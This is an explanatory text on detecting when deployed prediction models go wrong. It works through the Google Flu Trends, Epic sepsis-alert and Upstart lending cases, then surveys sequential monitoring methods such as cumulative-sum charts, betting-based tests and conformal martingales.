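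### Google Flu Trends as a test case

Ginsberg and colleagues wanted to estimate flu activity one to two weeks before the CDC published its figures. They compared each of 50 million common search queries with past CDC data and kept the 45 that together gave the best fit. The model's only input was the combined share of all searches made up by those queries. The researchers warned that worry among healthy people could increase such searches and make the estimates too high.

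At first, the errors at the height of each flu season had no consistent direction. According to *Wikipedia Usage Estimates Prevalence of Influenza-Like Illness in the United States*, Google Flu Trends' highest estimate was 0.61 percentage points below the CDC figure for the same week in 2009–10, 0.47 points below it in 2010–11, and 1.12 points above it in 2011–12. The 2011–12 estimate also peaked about ten weeks before the CDC figure did, although the service's engineers cared most about timing.

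Lazer and colleagues found that Google's estimate was too high in 100 of 108 weeks between 21 August 2011 and 1 September 2013. If the errors were independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, the expected number of overestimates would be 54, with a standard deviation of 5.2. The observed 100 is almost nine standard deviations above that.

That overstates the evidence, because each week's error helped predict the next week's, so the 108 weeks contained less information than 108 independent tests. The period also begins when the high estimates began, a date that could be known only in hindsight. Still, even if the dependence tripled the standard deviation, 100 would be almost three standard deviations above 54.

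If Google had used the rule of eight errors in a row with the same sign, the date of the alarm would have depended on when the eight exceptions occurred. With no exceptions in the first eight weeks, the rule would have been met in the week ending 15 October 2011. With exceptions scattered at random, it would have taken 11 or 12 weeks on average. The CDC published its figures six days after the end of each week, so the alarm would probably have come between 21 October and mid-November 2011.

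If the exceptions had been spaced to break up every possible run, the alarm could have come as late as January 2013. This is unlikely, because errors that persist from week to week tend to produce long runs. But persistence also causes false alarms, so the same rule might have raised an alarm in earlier seasons. Delphi's *Google Flu Trends* archive has the weekly estimates, which an analyst could compare with the CDC's figures to find the exact date of the alarm.

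An alarm in mid-November would have come about six weeks before Google's estimate for the first week of 2012, which was about 65% too high. There was little flu at the time, so the error was only 1.13 percentage points and was easy to overlook. It would also have come 14 months before the largest error. Copeland and colleagues give these figures for the worst weeks:

| Week starting | CDC | Google Flu Trends | Signed error, percentage points |
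|---|---|---|---|
| 23 December 2012 | 6.07% | 7.90% | +1.83 |
| 30 December 2012 | 4.65% | 8.62% | +3.97 |
| 6 January 2013 | 4.33% | 10.11% | +5.78 |
| 13 January 2013 | 4.52% | 10.56% | +6.04 |
| 20 January 2013 | 4.22% | 9.41% | +5.19 |

The monitors would also have responded at different speeds over these five weeks. The earlier mean absolute error of 0.30 suggests a standard deviation of about 0.38. A cumulative-sum chart that started at zero on 23 December would have reached 4.4 in the first week and far exceeded 5 in the second. The tracking signal, calculated over the same weeks, would not have passed 4 until the fifth.

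Google monitored the model's inputs for sudden, short spikes in searches because, Copeland and colleagues explain, news stories usually caused spikes of three to seven days. The system therefore missed searches that stayed high all season. They blamed the overestimates on people reacting to media coverage. Lazer and colleagues doubted this, because the model had done relatively well during earlier flu scares and the large percentage errors had begun in 2011–12. They thought changes to Google's search engine were at least partly responsible. In June 2011, for example, Google announced that it had started suggesting related searches, which could have increased flu queries without more flu. The cause is still uncertain, but monitoring signed errors would have detected the overestimates in either case.

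### Using past errors to correct new predictions

If last week's error helps predict this week's, the organisation can also use it to improve the prediction. In October 2013, Google Flu Trends was using a revised model that reduced the influence of media-driven spikes. Lazer and colleagues found that in the model's first season, its estimates were still too high in 23 of 31 weeks, and its estimated peak was about 30% too high. If the errors were independent and equally likely to be high or low, 23 or more high weeks out of 31 would occur about 0.5% of the time, but these errors were again related from week to week.

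The revised model had a mean absolute error of 0.211 percentage points, not significantly better than the 0.233 from a simple model that used only older CDC figures and the time of year. Combining Google's estimates with the CDC data and Google's recent errors reduced the mean absolute error to 0.085. With only about 30 weeks of national data, that improvement could have been due to chance, but across the country's ten health regions it was statistically significant.

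Kandula and Shaman found a similar benefit over a longer period when they corrected each estimate using the previous three weeks of official figures and Google estimates. The correction cut the mean squared error by 44% across four seasons, and by 89% in 2012–13. They argue that critics judged Google Flu Trends too harshly, since its developers meant it to supplement official data, not replace them. The results support this, but they also mean that Google could have avoided most of its worst error with data that were already public.

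Medical Economics reported that Google later rebuilt the service to include CDC data. Kandula and Shaman found that this final version was not markedly better than earlier ones, so adding official data doesn't guarantee a better model.

An organisation that corrects its predictions in this way should log and monitor both the original and corrected values. Otherwise, the correction could hide a growing fault in the model until the fault changes faster than the correction can adjust.

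### Grouping errors by the right date

When outcomes arrive weeks or months after the predictions, each error has a prediction date and an outcome date. Many reports group errors by outcome date, such as all homes sold in September. This can mix predictions made before a change with those made after it.

Suppose a company that resells homes replaces its pricing model on 1 July. The old model's predictions are 4% too low and the new model's are 4% too high. The company makes the same number of predictions every month, and a quarter of the homes priced in a given month sell in each of the next four months.

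| Month of sale | Sales priced by the old model | Mean signed error |
|---|---|---|
| July | 100% | −4% |
| August | 75% | −2% |
| September | 50% | 0% |
| October | 25% | +2% |
| November | 0% | +4% |

In September the average error is zero, although every prediction is wrong by 4%. The sudden change of model looks like a gradual improvement followed by a gradual decline. If the company groups the errors by prediction date, the average is −4% for June and +4% for July. The first July predictions have outcomes in August, so the company could notice the problem three months before the November report. But homes that sell quickly may not be typical, so the company should compare them with homes from earlier months that sold equally quickly.

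Grouping by outcome date can also lead a company to correct the same error twice. If it repairs the new model in October, homes priced before the repair will keep selling until January, so predictions will still look too high in the monthly average. A manager who sees only that average might lower the predictions again and make them too low.

Grouping only by prediction date is not enough either, because a change in the market can affect predictions the company has already made. If house prices suddenly fall by 5% on 1 July, homes priced in the spring but sold after that date will all sell for less than predicted. The errors jump in July when grouped by sale date, but rise gradually from March to June when grouped by prediction date, because more of the homes priced later were still unsold when prices fell. Comparing the two groupings therefore helps distinguish a change in the market, which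 produces a jump by outcome date, from a problem with the model or its inputs, which produces a jump by prediction date.

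## Detecting one-sided streaks of decisions

An organisation can't calculate signed errors until it knows the outcomes, but it knows its models' decisions immediately. A decision streak, an unusually long or dense series of decisions in one direction, can therefore be an early sign of trouble. Such a streak is weaker evidence than a streak of positive errors like the one at Google Flu Trends, because every decision may be right.

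If a lender's model normally approves 90% of applications but has approved 194 of the last 200, there are several possible causes. The model may be faulty, because an update introduced a bug or because it scores a new kind of applicant wrongly. The applicants may really be safer, perhaps because an advertising campaign reached people with higher incomes. An input may have broken, so that everyone's existing debts appear as zero. Or somebody may have lowered the cut-off score for approval.

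Some changes in conditions produce no streak. If the same kinds of people keep applying but more of them later lose their jobs, the model still approves 90% of applicants while losses grow.

### How long a run is normal

Schilling (1994), in *Long Run Predictions*, explains how to estimate the longest unbroken run that chance alone would produce. If a model makes 1,000 independent decisions and approves 90% of cases, it refuses about 100, and a run of approvals can start after each refusal. About 90% of these runs include at least one approval, 81% at least two, and so on. For n decisions with approval rate p, the expected number of runs with at least R approvals is n(1 − p)pᴿ. The typical longest run is the value of R at which this number falls to 1:

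R = log[n(1 − p)] / log(1/p)

This is the logarithm of n(1 − p) to base 1/p. For the lender, it is log(100)/log(1.11), or about 44. The table gives results for 1,000 decisions. Its ranges use Schilling's approximation, and its last column gives the run length that chance would produce in only about 1% of such series.

| Normal rate of the decision | Typical longest run | 95% range | Run reached by chance about 1% of the time |
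|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9 | 7 to 14 | 16 |
| 75% | 19 | 15 to 32 | 36 |
| 90% | 44 | 31 to 79 | 87 |

Forty approvals in a row would be extraordinary for a model that normally approves half its cases, but unremarkable for one that approves 90%. People tend to underestimate how long chance runs can be. Schilling notes that when people invent a sequence of coin tosses, they rarely include more than four or five heads in a row, although 63% of real sequences of 250 tosses contain a run of at least seven heads.

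### Why counts usually detect more

A single refusal ends a run of approvals, even if the model then approves another 50 applicants. Counting approvals in a window, such as the last 200 decisions, avoids this problem. At a normal approval rate of 90%, the expected count is 180 and the standard deviation is √(200 × 0.9 × 0.1), or 4.2. The lender's 194 approvals are therefore about 3.3 standard deviations above the expected count, and the exact chance of 194 or more is about 1 in 7,000. A check on run length would miss this excess if the six refusals were evenly spaced, because the longest run would be only 28, shorter than the longest run normally expected in 1,000 decisions.

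The next table compares two rules on a single batch of 200 independent decisions.

| Rule | False alarm at the normal 90% | Alarm if the rate has risen to 97% |
|---|---|---|
| At least 87 approvals in a row | 0.13% | 31% |
| At least 194 approvals in total | 0.015% | 61% |

The count detects the change twice as often and raises far fewer false alarms. Runs are better when a model gets stuck and approves everyone. In that case, the first rule raises an alarm after at most 87 decisions, whereas a count over the latest 200 takes about 140 because most of the old refusals must leave the window first. *An Extreme Value Theory for Long Head Runs* (Gordon, Schilling and Waterman, 1986) provides an intermediate option by extending the theory to runs interrupted by a fixed number of exceptions.

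All these figures hold only if decisions are independent, but similar cases often arrive together. A safer approach is to measure how much the count varied between past windows. If the lender's counts in stable months had a standard deviation of 8, then 194 approvals would be only 1.75 standard deviations above the expected count.

### Allowing for the mix of cases, the money and the group

Suppose half the lender's applicants are normally existing customers and half are new, and it approves 98% of the existing customers and 82% of the new ones. If the latest 200 applicants include 170 existing customers and 30 new ones, the expected number of approvals is 170 × 0.98 + 30 × 0.82, or about 191. The standard deviation, by the same formula as for predicted defaults, is 2.8. The 194 approvals are only one standard deviation above the expected number, so the mix of applicants explains most of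 the streak.

This adjustment can hide a fault if it uses a broken input. If a software error marks every applicant as an existing customer, the expected number of approvals rises to 196 and the streak seems to disappear. The lender should therefore take the customer type from its account records rather than from the data the model received.

Counting approvals can also miss a streak among the largest loans. For example, a lender might receive 190 applications for $5,000, of which it normally approves 90%, and ten for $200,000, of which it normally approves half. If it approves 171 of the small loans and all ten large ones, the number of approvals is only 1.1 standard deviations above expectation, but the amount approved is $1 million, or 3.2 standard deviations, above expectation. With so few large loans, it is better to calculate the exact probability of approving all ten, which is 1 in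 1,024.

These measures can diverge widely, as they did at Upstart, an American company whose models assess borrowers for banks and investors. According to its *UPST Earnings Call Transcript* (2025), the number of loans rose 15% in the third quarter of 2025, but the average loan was 12% smaller, so the amount lent rose only about 1%. Meanwhile, the share of applications that became loans fell from 23.9% to 20.6%. Someone monitoring only the number of loans would have concluded that lending was expanding, although the models had become more cautious.

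A streak in one region can go unnoticed in the total, just as a rise in defaults among new customers can. If one of ten regions approves 194 of 200 applications and each of the others approves its usual 180, the total is 1,814 of 2,000, only about one standard deviation above the usual 1,800. Opposite streaks in two regions could cancel out completely.

OCC's *Credit Scoring Models* (1997), guidance from a US bank regulator, told banks to review tracking reports on their models, including cases where staff overrode the score. It also warned that some banks were using models on applicants or in areas the models weren't developed for. The regulator withdrew this guidance in April 2026. Its replacement, OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), covers monitoring but sets no enforceable standards.

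### The Epic sepsis model in 24 hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic Systems, which supplies hospitals with patient-record software, offers a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100 and alerts staff when the score reaches a cut-off. In April 2020, the University of Michigan paused the alerts after nurses said there were too many.

In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) examined whether the number of alerts had really risen. They collected the model's scores from four health systems between November 2019 and April 2020, lined up the hospitals by the date of their first COVID-19 case, and counted at most one alert per patient per day. They applied a cut-off of 6 throughout, so a changed cut-off could not explain any rise.

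| Week, relative to the first COVID-19 case | Patients | Alerts per day | Alerts per 100 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks before | 10,159 | 953 | 9.4 |
| Week of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9.4 |
| 1 week after | 8,593 | 911 | 10.6 |
| 2 weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15.2 |
| 3 weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 20.5 |
| 5 weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23.0 |

From three weeks before the first case to three weeks after it, alerts per day rose 43% while the number of patients fell 35%. Alerts per patient therefore rose to about 2.2 times their earlier level.

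Dividing the number of alerts by the number of patients would have given an earlier warning. Over the nine weeks up to and including the first case, the rate stayed between 8.5 and 9.6 alerts per 100 patients, with a standard deviation of about 0.4. The next week it rose to 10.6, more than three standard deviations above its average, although the number of alerts was slightly below average. The number of alerts did not leave its normal range until the week after that.

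Michigan paused its alerts three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient. If its own alert rate followed the average, a weekly check could have shown the change one to two weeks before the pause.

Measuring normal variation matters because, in the same data, a monitor that assumed alerts were independent would have treated ordinary weeks as alarming. With about 10,000 patients a day, independent alerts would have made the weekly rate vary by only about 0.1 per 100 patients. The actual variation was about four times as large, partly because many patients stay for several days.

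### What the rise in alerts proves about error

Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy, so the increase shows that the alerts became a larger burden, but not that more of them were wrong. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so their patients were sicker on average. More than a quarter of patients hospitalised with COVID-19 in the first wave needed a transfer to intensive care or died.

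The absence of healthier patients can't explain the whole increase. Even if none of the missing patients would have set off an alert, removing them would have left 953 alerts among 6,634 patients, or 14.4 per 100. The actual rate reached 20.5, so the remaining patients must have had higher scores than before. This could be because more of them had sepsis, because COVID-19 raised the scores of patients without sepsis, or both.

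Sicker patients may also have made the model less accurate. In *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, Malcom describes research on more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals. The model performed worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several conditions at once. It was already weak at some sites. At one large academic centre, it missed two thirds of patients with sepsis while issuing alerts on 18% of hospitalisations, according to *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a guide to AI for clinicians.

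A hospital could have checked what share of alerts preceded sepsis. Suppose 10% did before the pandemic, or 95 of the 953 daily alerts. If correct alerts had stayed at 95 a day while the total rose to 1,363, the share would have fallen to 7%. If the share had stayed at 10%, the model would have been detecting more sepsis, and the extra alerts would have been as accurate as the old ones. Even accurate alerts might have been unhelpful, because many hospitals designed their response for bacterial sepsis.

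Alert rates generally rose at the larger hospitals and varied more at the smaller ones. Because the hospitals used the same model during the same pandemic, either a fault in the model or a real change in patients could explain the simultaneous rise. Comparing different models on the same patients can help separate the two. Whatever the cause, many hospitals received the extra alerts when their staff had the least time to deal with them.

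### How hospitals check the model now

Epic released a second version of the model in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it by August 2025, while more than 100 organisations still used the original. In a study of 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems, the new version was more accurate than the old one at every site.

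Staff would still have to assess 21 to 35 alerts, depending on the site, to find one patient who would develop sepsis within 12 hours. The cut-off needed to catch 60% of sepsis patients also varied, from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. A hospital that copied another's cut-off could therefore see far more or fewer alerts without any change in its patients.

The study recommends that hospitals test the model on their own patients, silence repeated alerts and help staff identify false ones. Its recommendations do not include continuously monitoring the alert rate. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* notes that American and European regulators encourage monitoring but do not specify how to detect declining performance, and that many health systems lack the infrastructure and expertise for it. So there is little public evidence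 that hospitals would now detect a similar rise in alerts before their nurses did.

A hospital that monitors the rate should count scores above the cut-off before it silences repeated alerts. Otherwise, a patient whose score stays high all day counts the same as one whose score is high only briefly.

### A routine for checking a streak

With enough decisions, an organisation can be certain that something has changed without knowing what. Upstart received more than 2 million applications in the quarter when its conversion rate fell by 3.3 percentage points. If applications were independent, chance would typically move the rate by only about 0.03 points. But Upstart's chief technology officer, Paul Gu, said that the models had responded partly to real changes in the economy and partly to sampling error in recent repayment data. Applications share that sampling error, so a large number of them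 does not average it out.

Dave Girouard, Upstart's chief executive, said the model was "maybe overreacting" but also that the system was behaving as designed. American Banker's *Upstart stock drops as AI model 'overreacts' to macro signals* (2025) reported that analysts at the investment bank Jefferies found the company's explanation confusing. An investor later sued, alleging that the model was too conservative, according to Bloomberg Government's *Lending Platform Upstart Sued Again Over AI Performance on Risks* (2026).

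A lender should first check whether the measure itself has changed. Upstart revised its definition of the conversion rate in the fourth quarter of 2025 and recalculated the earlier figures. Otherwise, the new definition could have looked like a change in lending. The rate also depends on how many customers accept their offers, so a lender should monitor its approvals separately.

The organisation can then run stored cases from a stable month through the current system. If the lender's model now approves 97% of these old applications instead of 90%, the model, the cut-off or the surrounding software has changed. If it still approves 90%, the cause is more likely to be the new applications or the data that describe them.

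Reviewers should examine a random sample of decisions from the streak, mixed with similar decisions from a stable period, without knowing which period each came from. With 50 approvals from each period, a rise in wrong approvals from 10% to 30% would be about 2.6 standard deviations. Detecting a smaller rise would take a larger sample. Reviewers should also check cases when one kind of decision becomes less frequent. *Co-Lifecycle Governance for Learning Medical AI* gives an illustrative case in which clinicians notice fewer sepsis alerts, and the hospital reviews patients' charts to find out whether the model has deteriorated before the developer recalibrates it.

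The organisation should check the model's inputs for fields that are newly blank, frozen at one value or recorded in different units. It can also compare the sampled cases' inputs with the original documents. If it suspects one field, it can correct that field and rerun the model. If approvals return to 90%, the field probably caused the streak.

A deployed model's decisions can be compared with those of a simple baseline, such as a model with a few reliable inputs or an earlier version that runs without affecting decisions. Upstart's *2025 Access to Credit Report* compared the company's main model with a seven-input one, adjusted to a similar level of risk, by simulating the decisions of both. The four health systems in the 2026 sepsis study kept the original model running silently after switching to the new one, which would allow a similar comparison.

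If the decisions of the main model and the simple model shift together, the cases may have changed or a shared input may have broken. If only the main model's decisions shift, a fault in that model becomes more likely, but the simple model may lack the information to reflect a real change.

A lender can check early partial outcomes, such as the share of borrowers who miss their first payment, and compare that share with the share among earlier borrowers. If approvals rose because applicants were safer, missed first payments should not become more common. Hospitals can look at test results and diagnoses in the days after an alert, but these are harder to interpret. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) points out that clinicians act on predictions to prevent the predicted harm, which changes the outcomes used to judge the model. If prompt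 treatment prevents sepsis, a useful alert looks like a false one, so the hospital also needs to record what staff did after each alert.

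## Setting alarm thresholds for continuous monitoring

An ordinary 5% significance test raises an alarm 5% of the time when nothing has changed. That may be acceptable for a single test, but a monitor repeats the test every day. If each day's test uses new data, the chance of at least one false alarm in n days is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 51% after two weeks and 95% after two months. If each test reuses all the data so far, this chance grows more slowly but still approaches 100%.

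Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, simulated streams of yes-or-no results whose true rate stayed at 60%. Their test kept to its nominal false-alarm rate of 10% when they used it once. When they repeated it as new results arrived, the share of streams with a false alarm quickly passed 10%.

One remedy is to divide the 5% among the days, for example by allowing 2.5% on the first day, 1.25% on the second and so on. By the tenth day only 0.005% is left, so almost nothing would set off an alarm. If the shares shrink more slowly, in proportion to 1/day², the tenth day still gets only about 0.03%. Podkopaev and Ramdas found that such corrections make real changes much harder to detect, because they ignore the overlap between successive tests.

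### Two guarantees about false alarms

Statisticians usually design continuous monitors to provide one of two guarantees. One is a long average run length (the average number of cases before a false alarm). The other is a limit, such as 5%, on the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however long the monitor runs.

A cumulative-sum chart is usually designed for a long average run length before a false alarm. With an allowance k of 0.5 and an alarm at 5, that average is 465 cases, and the chart takes about 10 cases to detect a shift of one standard deviation. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* and the statistical software JMP both give these figures. Siegmund's approximation, a standard formula for these charts, gives 469 and 10.3.

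These figures are for a chart that covers errors in both directions. A chart that covers only one direction gives false alarms half as often, about once every 931 cases. Run lengths are measured in cases, so the time between false alarms depends on how quickly cases arrive. The two-sided chart gives a false alarm about every 15 months if it receives one case a day, and about two a day if it receives 1,000.

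A long average run length doesn't rule out an early false alarm. With an average of 465 cases, the chance of a false alarm in the first 100 is about 20%. In *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales*, Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026) therefore also guarantee that if their method's average run length is at least γ, its chance of a false alarm in the first m cases is at most m/γ.

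They also explain why no monitor can offer both of the usual guarantees. If the chance of ever raising a false alarm is 5%, the monitor runs forever without one in the other 95% of cases, so its average run length is infinite. A monitor with a finite average run length is therefore certain to raise a false alarm eventually. They recommend limiting the chance of any false alarm when even one would be unacceptable, and using the average run length when occasional false alarms are tolerable.

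### Testing by betting

Testing by betting can limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm. An analyst starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and, before each outcome arrives, bets part of it that the error will be positive. The odds must be fair as long as nothing has changed, so that the stake is not expected to grow.

Suppose positive and negative errors are normally equally likely, whatever the previous errors were. Each time, the analyst bets half the stake at even odds that the next error will be positive. A positive error multiplies the stake by 1.5 and a negative one by 0.5. These average to 1, so the bet is fair. If the stake grows a lot, that is evidence that positive errors have become more common.

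The monitor raises an alarm when the stake reaches 1/α, where α is the acceptable chance of ever raising a false alarm. If that chance is 5%, the threshold is 20. This works because, by Ville's inequality, a stake that starts at 1, never goes below zero and cannot be expected to grow has at most an α chance of ever reaching 1/α.

To see why, imagine that 1,000 companies each start with $1, that nothing has changed at any of them, and that each stops betting if it reaches $20. The bets are fair, so the companies' expected total stays at $1,000. No company's stake can be negative, so the companies that reach $20 can't be expected to hold more than $1,000 between them. At most 50 of the 1,000 companies, or 5%, can therefore be expected to reach $20 and raise a false alarm.

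If the stake starts at 1, eight positive errors in a row raise it to 1.5⁸, or 25.6, which is past the threshold of 20. Seven raise it only to 17.1. If six of every eight errors are positive, each group of eight multiplies the stake by 1.5⁶ × 0.5², or about 2.85, so it passes 20 by the 24th case.

The size of the bet affects how quickly the monitor detects a change, but not the false-alarm guarantee. If 60% of errors become positive, betting half the stake each time tends to shrink it, despite the real change. Betting a fifth each time tends to make the stake grow, and it typically reaches 20 after about 150 cases. The analyst can adjust the bet as long as each bet depends only on past data.

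The odds must match how often errors are positive under normal conditions. If 60% of errors are normally positive, a bet that halves the stake after a negative error should multiply it by only 1.33 after a positive one, so that the expected stake stays the same (0.6 × 1.33 + 0.4 × 0.5 ≈ 1).

### Monitoring a deployed model's error rate

Much of the later work on deployed models builds on the method of Podkopaev and Ramdas, which raises an alarm only when a model's performance has worsened unacceptably. They argue that many distribution shifts are harmless and that alarms about them waste time and money.

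The method compares an upper bound on the model's error rate before deployment, calculated from a reference sample, with a lower bound on its error rate since deployment. The monitor recalculates the lower bound as outcomes arrive, and the bound remains valid however often it is checked. The monitor raises an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound by more than a chosen tolerance. For example, if a model was wrong on 10% of 1,000 reference cases, the upper bound is 12.5% and the tolerance is 5 percentage points, the alarm comes once the lower bound, calculated at the chosen confidence level, exceeds 17.5%.

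In one experiment, researchers altered images of handwritten digits in several ways. People would have thought that shifting the digits within the image was the least harmful change, but it was the only one that consistently reduced the model's accuracy. In another experiment, only the heaviest of three levels of artificial fog consistently did unacceptable harm. A monitor designed to detect any change in the images could have raised alarms about the harmless alterations too.

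When conditions vary, the method monitors the average error rate since monitoring began, which can hide a late change. If the error rate is 10% for 1,000 cases and then jumps to 30%, the average takes another 600 cases to reach 17.5%, even before allowing for uncertainty.

Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, instead test whether the current error rate ever exceeds a limit. Each outcome multiplies the stake by

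1 + λ(z − ε)

where z is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, ε is the highest acceptable error rate, and λ sets the size of the bet. With ε = 0.1 and λ = 2, a wrong prediction multiplies the stake by 2.8 and a right one by 0.8. At an error rate of exactly 10%, the average factor is 1. At 30%, the stake typically reaches 20 after about 20 cases.

Timans and colleagues tested this on image classification, satellite photographs and ship turbines. A simple running average of the error rate produced too many false alarms. The betting monitor kept false alarms within the limit. Of the methods that did so, it was the fastest on the satellite data, though slower than the running average. It can still take longer to detect a change that comes late, because its stake shrinks while the model performs well.

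### Ranking errors with conformal p-values

Betting on the sign of an error ignores its size, and betting on its size seems to require knowing how errors are normally distributed. Conformal p-values avoid this by ranking each new error among earlier ones. The p-value is the share of errors, including the new one, that are at least as large as the new one. If only two of 99 stored signed errors are larger than the new one, the p-value is about 0.03. (The full definition breaks ties at random.)

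If nothing has changed and the order of cases carries no information, every rank is equally likely, so the p-value averages 0.5. An analyst who suspects that predictions have become too high can multiply the stake by 1 + (0.5 − p), which is 1.47 for a p-value of 0.03 and 0.6 for a p-value of 0.9. This factor averages 1 while nothing has changed, so the stake's expected next value equals its current value. A quantity with this property is called a martingale, and a stake built from these bets is a conformal test martingale.

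*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) adapts this method to ignore mild changes in the mix of cases. A second monitor tracks only the inputs. When it detects a change, the system gives more weight to past cases that resemble the new ones, and raises the main alarm only if the new errors still look unusual. For example, if a hospital starts to see more young adults, the system compares the new errors mainly with earlier errors for young adults. A main alarm when the second monitor has detected no change in the inputs suggests concept shift.

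On three datasets with concept shift, WATCH detected the change after an average of 116 to 190 cases when the chance of any false alarm was limited to 1%. Under the same limit, the method of Podkopaev and Ramdas took 537 to 803 cases. When Prinster and colleagues designed WATCH for an average run length of 20,000 cases, it took 102 to 156. The stricter 1% limit therefore lengthened WATCH's delay by about 13% to 22%, although the two settings are not exactly equivalent.

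Standard conformal martingales add each new error to the reference data, so errors made after a change gradually begin to look normal. Suppose there are 500 reference errors, and every error after a change is larger than all of them. The first new error has a p-value near zero. After 500 new errors, the average p-value is about 0.25, because half the reference errors now come from after the change. After 4,500, it is about 0.45, close to the normal average of 0.5.

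*Testing For Distribution Shifts with Conditional Conformal Test Martingales* (Shaer, Bar and colleagues, 2026) avoids contamination by comparing every new error with the same reference data. But simply freezing the reference data causes false alarms. If the 500 reference errors happen to be slightly low, later errors all look slightly high, and the analyst can keep winning bets although nothing has changed.

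Shaer and colleagues therefore subtract an allowance for this uncertainty from every bet. At 95% confidence, a standard formula gives an allowance of 0.043 for 1,000 reference errors and 0.136 for 100. The stake grows steadily only if the average p-value differs from 0.5 by more than the allowance. A shift of a tenth of a standard deviation moves the average by only about 0.03, so even 1,000 reference errors would usually be too few to detect it. The 5% limit on false alarms assumes that the allowance is large enough. There is a 5% chance that it isn't, so the overall chance of a false alarm could be as high as 9.75%.

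Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales*, replaced the allowance with exact odds. With nine reference errors, for example, a new error can fall below all nine, between two neighbours or above all nine, which makes ten possible positions. The first new error has a 1/10 chance of landing in each. If it lands above all nine, the chance that the next one does too rises to 2/11, because the reference errors now seem more likely to have been unusually low. These odds keep the overall chance of a false alarm within 5%. In the simulations that Shaer and colleagues had used, the new method reached an 80% detection rate sooner in every setting. But Kuang and Xia proved that a fixed amount of reference data limits what any method can detect if it makes no assumptions about the shape of the distribution.

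### Why late changes take longer to detect

Even without contamination, a betting monitor can be slow to detect a change if it has already lost most of its stake. Suppose the analyst starts with a stake of 1 and bets half the current stake on each error being positive. If 50 of the first 100 errors are positive, the stake falls to 0.75⁵⁰, or about 0.0000006. If every error after that is positive, the stake takes 43 more errors to reach an alarm threshold of 20, compared with eight from the initial stake.

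Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026), in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, measured how the detection delay of Shaer and colleagues' method depends on when a shift occurs. When the monitored values shifted by one standard deviation at the start, the median delay was 24 cases. When the same shift came after 4,000 normal cases, the delay was 216 cases, nine times as long. The method's reference data were fixed, so contamination of those data did not cause the longer delay.

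Their remedy is to divide the initial stake into many parts and start betting with a new part at every case. A simplified version uses 1,000 equal parts. A part that starts just after a change has lost nothing, but it must grow 20,000-fold to bring the total to 20 by itself. With half-stake bets, that takes 25 positive errors in a row, whether the change comes after 100 cases or 900. An undivided stake would need 327 in a row after 900 cases. For monitoring with no end date, Liu and colleagues use gradually smaller parts that add up to 1. They also adjust the bets automatically.

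After 4,000 normal cases, the restarting method detected 90% of one-standard-deviation shifts within 72 cases, compared with 245 for the earlier method. Another test monitored an image classifier's uncertainty about each of 8,000 ordinary photographs and the corrupted ones that followed. With 1,000 reference photographs, the restarting method detected the corruption after a median of 51 images, compared with 245 for the earlier method. Its false-alarm rate stayed below 5% in both tests. The older methods were slightly faster when the corruption came after only 125 ordinary photographs.

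Bhattacharyya and Ramdas also use restarts, for conformal martingales that keep adding new data to the reference set. In one simulation, restarting made detection about 350 times faster for the changes that came latest. The comparison used one fixed betting strategy, so the gain over a well-tuned monitor could be much smaller. Both papers prove that some extra delay is unavoidable if the chance of ever raising a false alarm must stay below a limit. With the best methods, the delay grows in proportion to the logarithm of the time before the change.

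An organisation that accepts occasional false alarms can use a simpler remedy and reset the stake to 1 whenever it falls below 1, much as the cumulative-sum chart resets to zero. Because each reset adds money that was not won by betting, a threshold of 20 guarantees only an average of at least 20 cases between false alarms. Guaranteeing an average of at least 10,000 cases requires a threshold of 10,000, which takes 23 positive errors in a row to reach with half-stake bets.

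### Errors that depend on earlier errors

Many of these guarantees fail if one error helps predict the next, as was the case with Google Flu Trends. Suppose half of all errors are positive, but each error has a 75% chance of having the same sign as the one before. The chance that the first eight are all positive is 0.5 × 0.75⁷, or 6.7%, compared with 0.4% for independent errors. A monitor that bets half its stake at even odds that each error will be positive would therefore exceed its 5% false-alarm limit within eight cases.

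If the analyst knows the pattern in the errors, they can adjust the odds for it. If a positive error follows another with probability 0.75, a winning half-stake bet on a second positive error should multiply the stake by only 1.17, because 0.75 × 1.17 + 0.25 × 0.5 ≈ 1. For numerical errors, the analyst can predict each error from the previous ones and monitor the difference between the predicted and actual error. Either way, the analyst has to estimate the pattern from a fixed, stable period.

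Conformal p-values don't remove the problem. Prinster and colleagues had to correct a theorem in earlier versions of their paper by adding the condition that each new case may depend on which earlier cases occurred, but not on their order. This condition fails if yesterday's error predicts today's better than last month's does, because the order then matters.

The method of Timans and colleagues does not require independent errors, but it requires the expected error rate, given what has already happened, to stay below the limit at every step. If a model is wrong on 5% of cases in most weeks and 20% in occasional bad weeks, its yearly average may be below a 10% limit, but the monitor can still correctly raise an alarm in a bad week. A company that considers such weeks normal needs a higher limit.

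Another approach is to set the threshold from past runs of the monitor. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) does this for AI agents, which complete tasks in a series of steps. Another model scores each step, and the scores depend on earlier ones. The method records the highest value the monitor reached during each successful task and sets the threshold so that few successful tasks would exceed it. This allows for any dependence among a task's scores, because each recorded maximum already reflects it.

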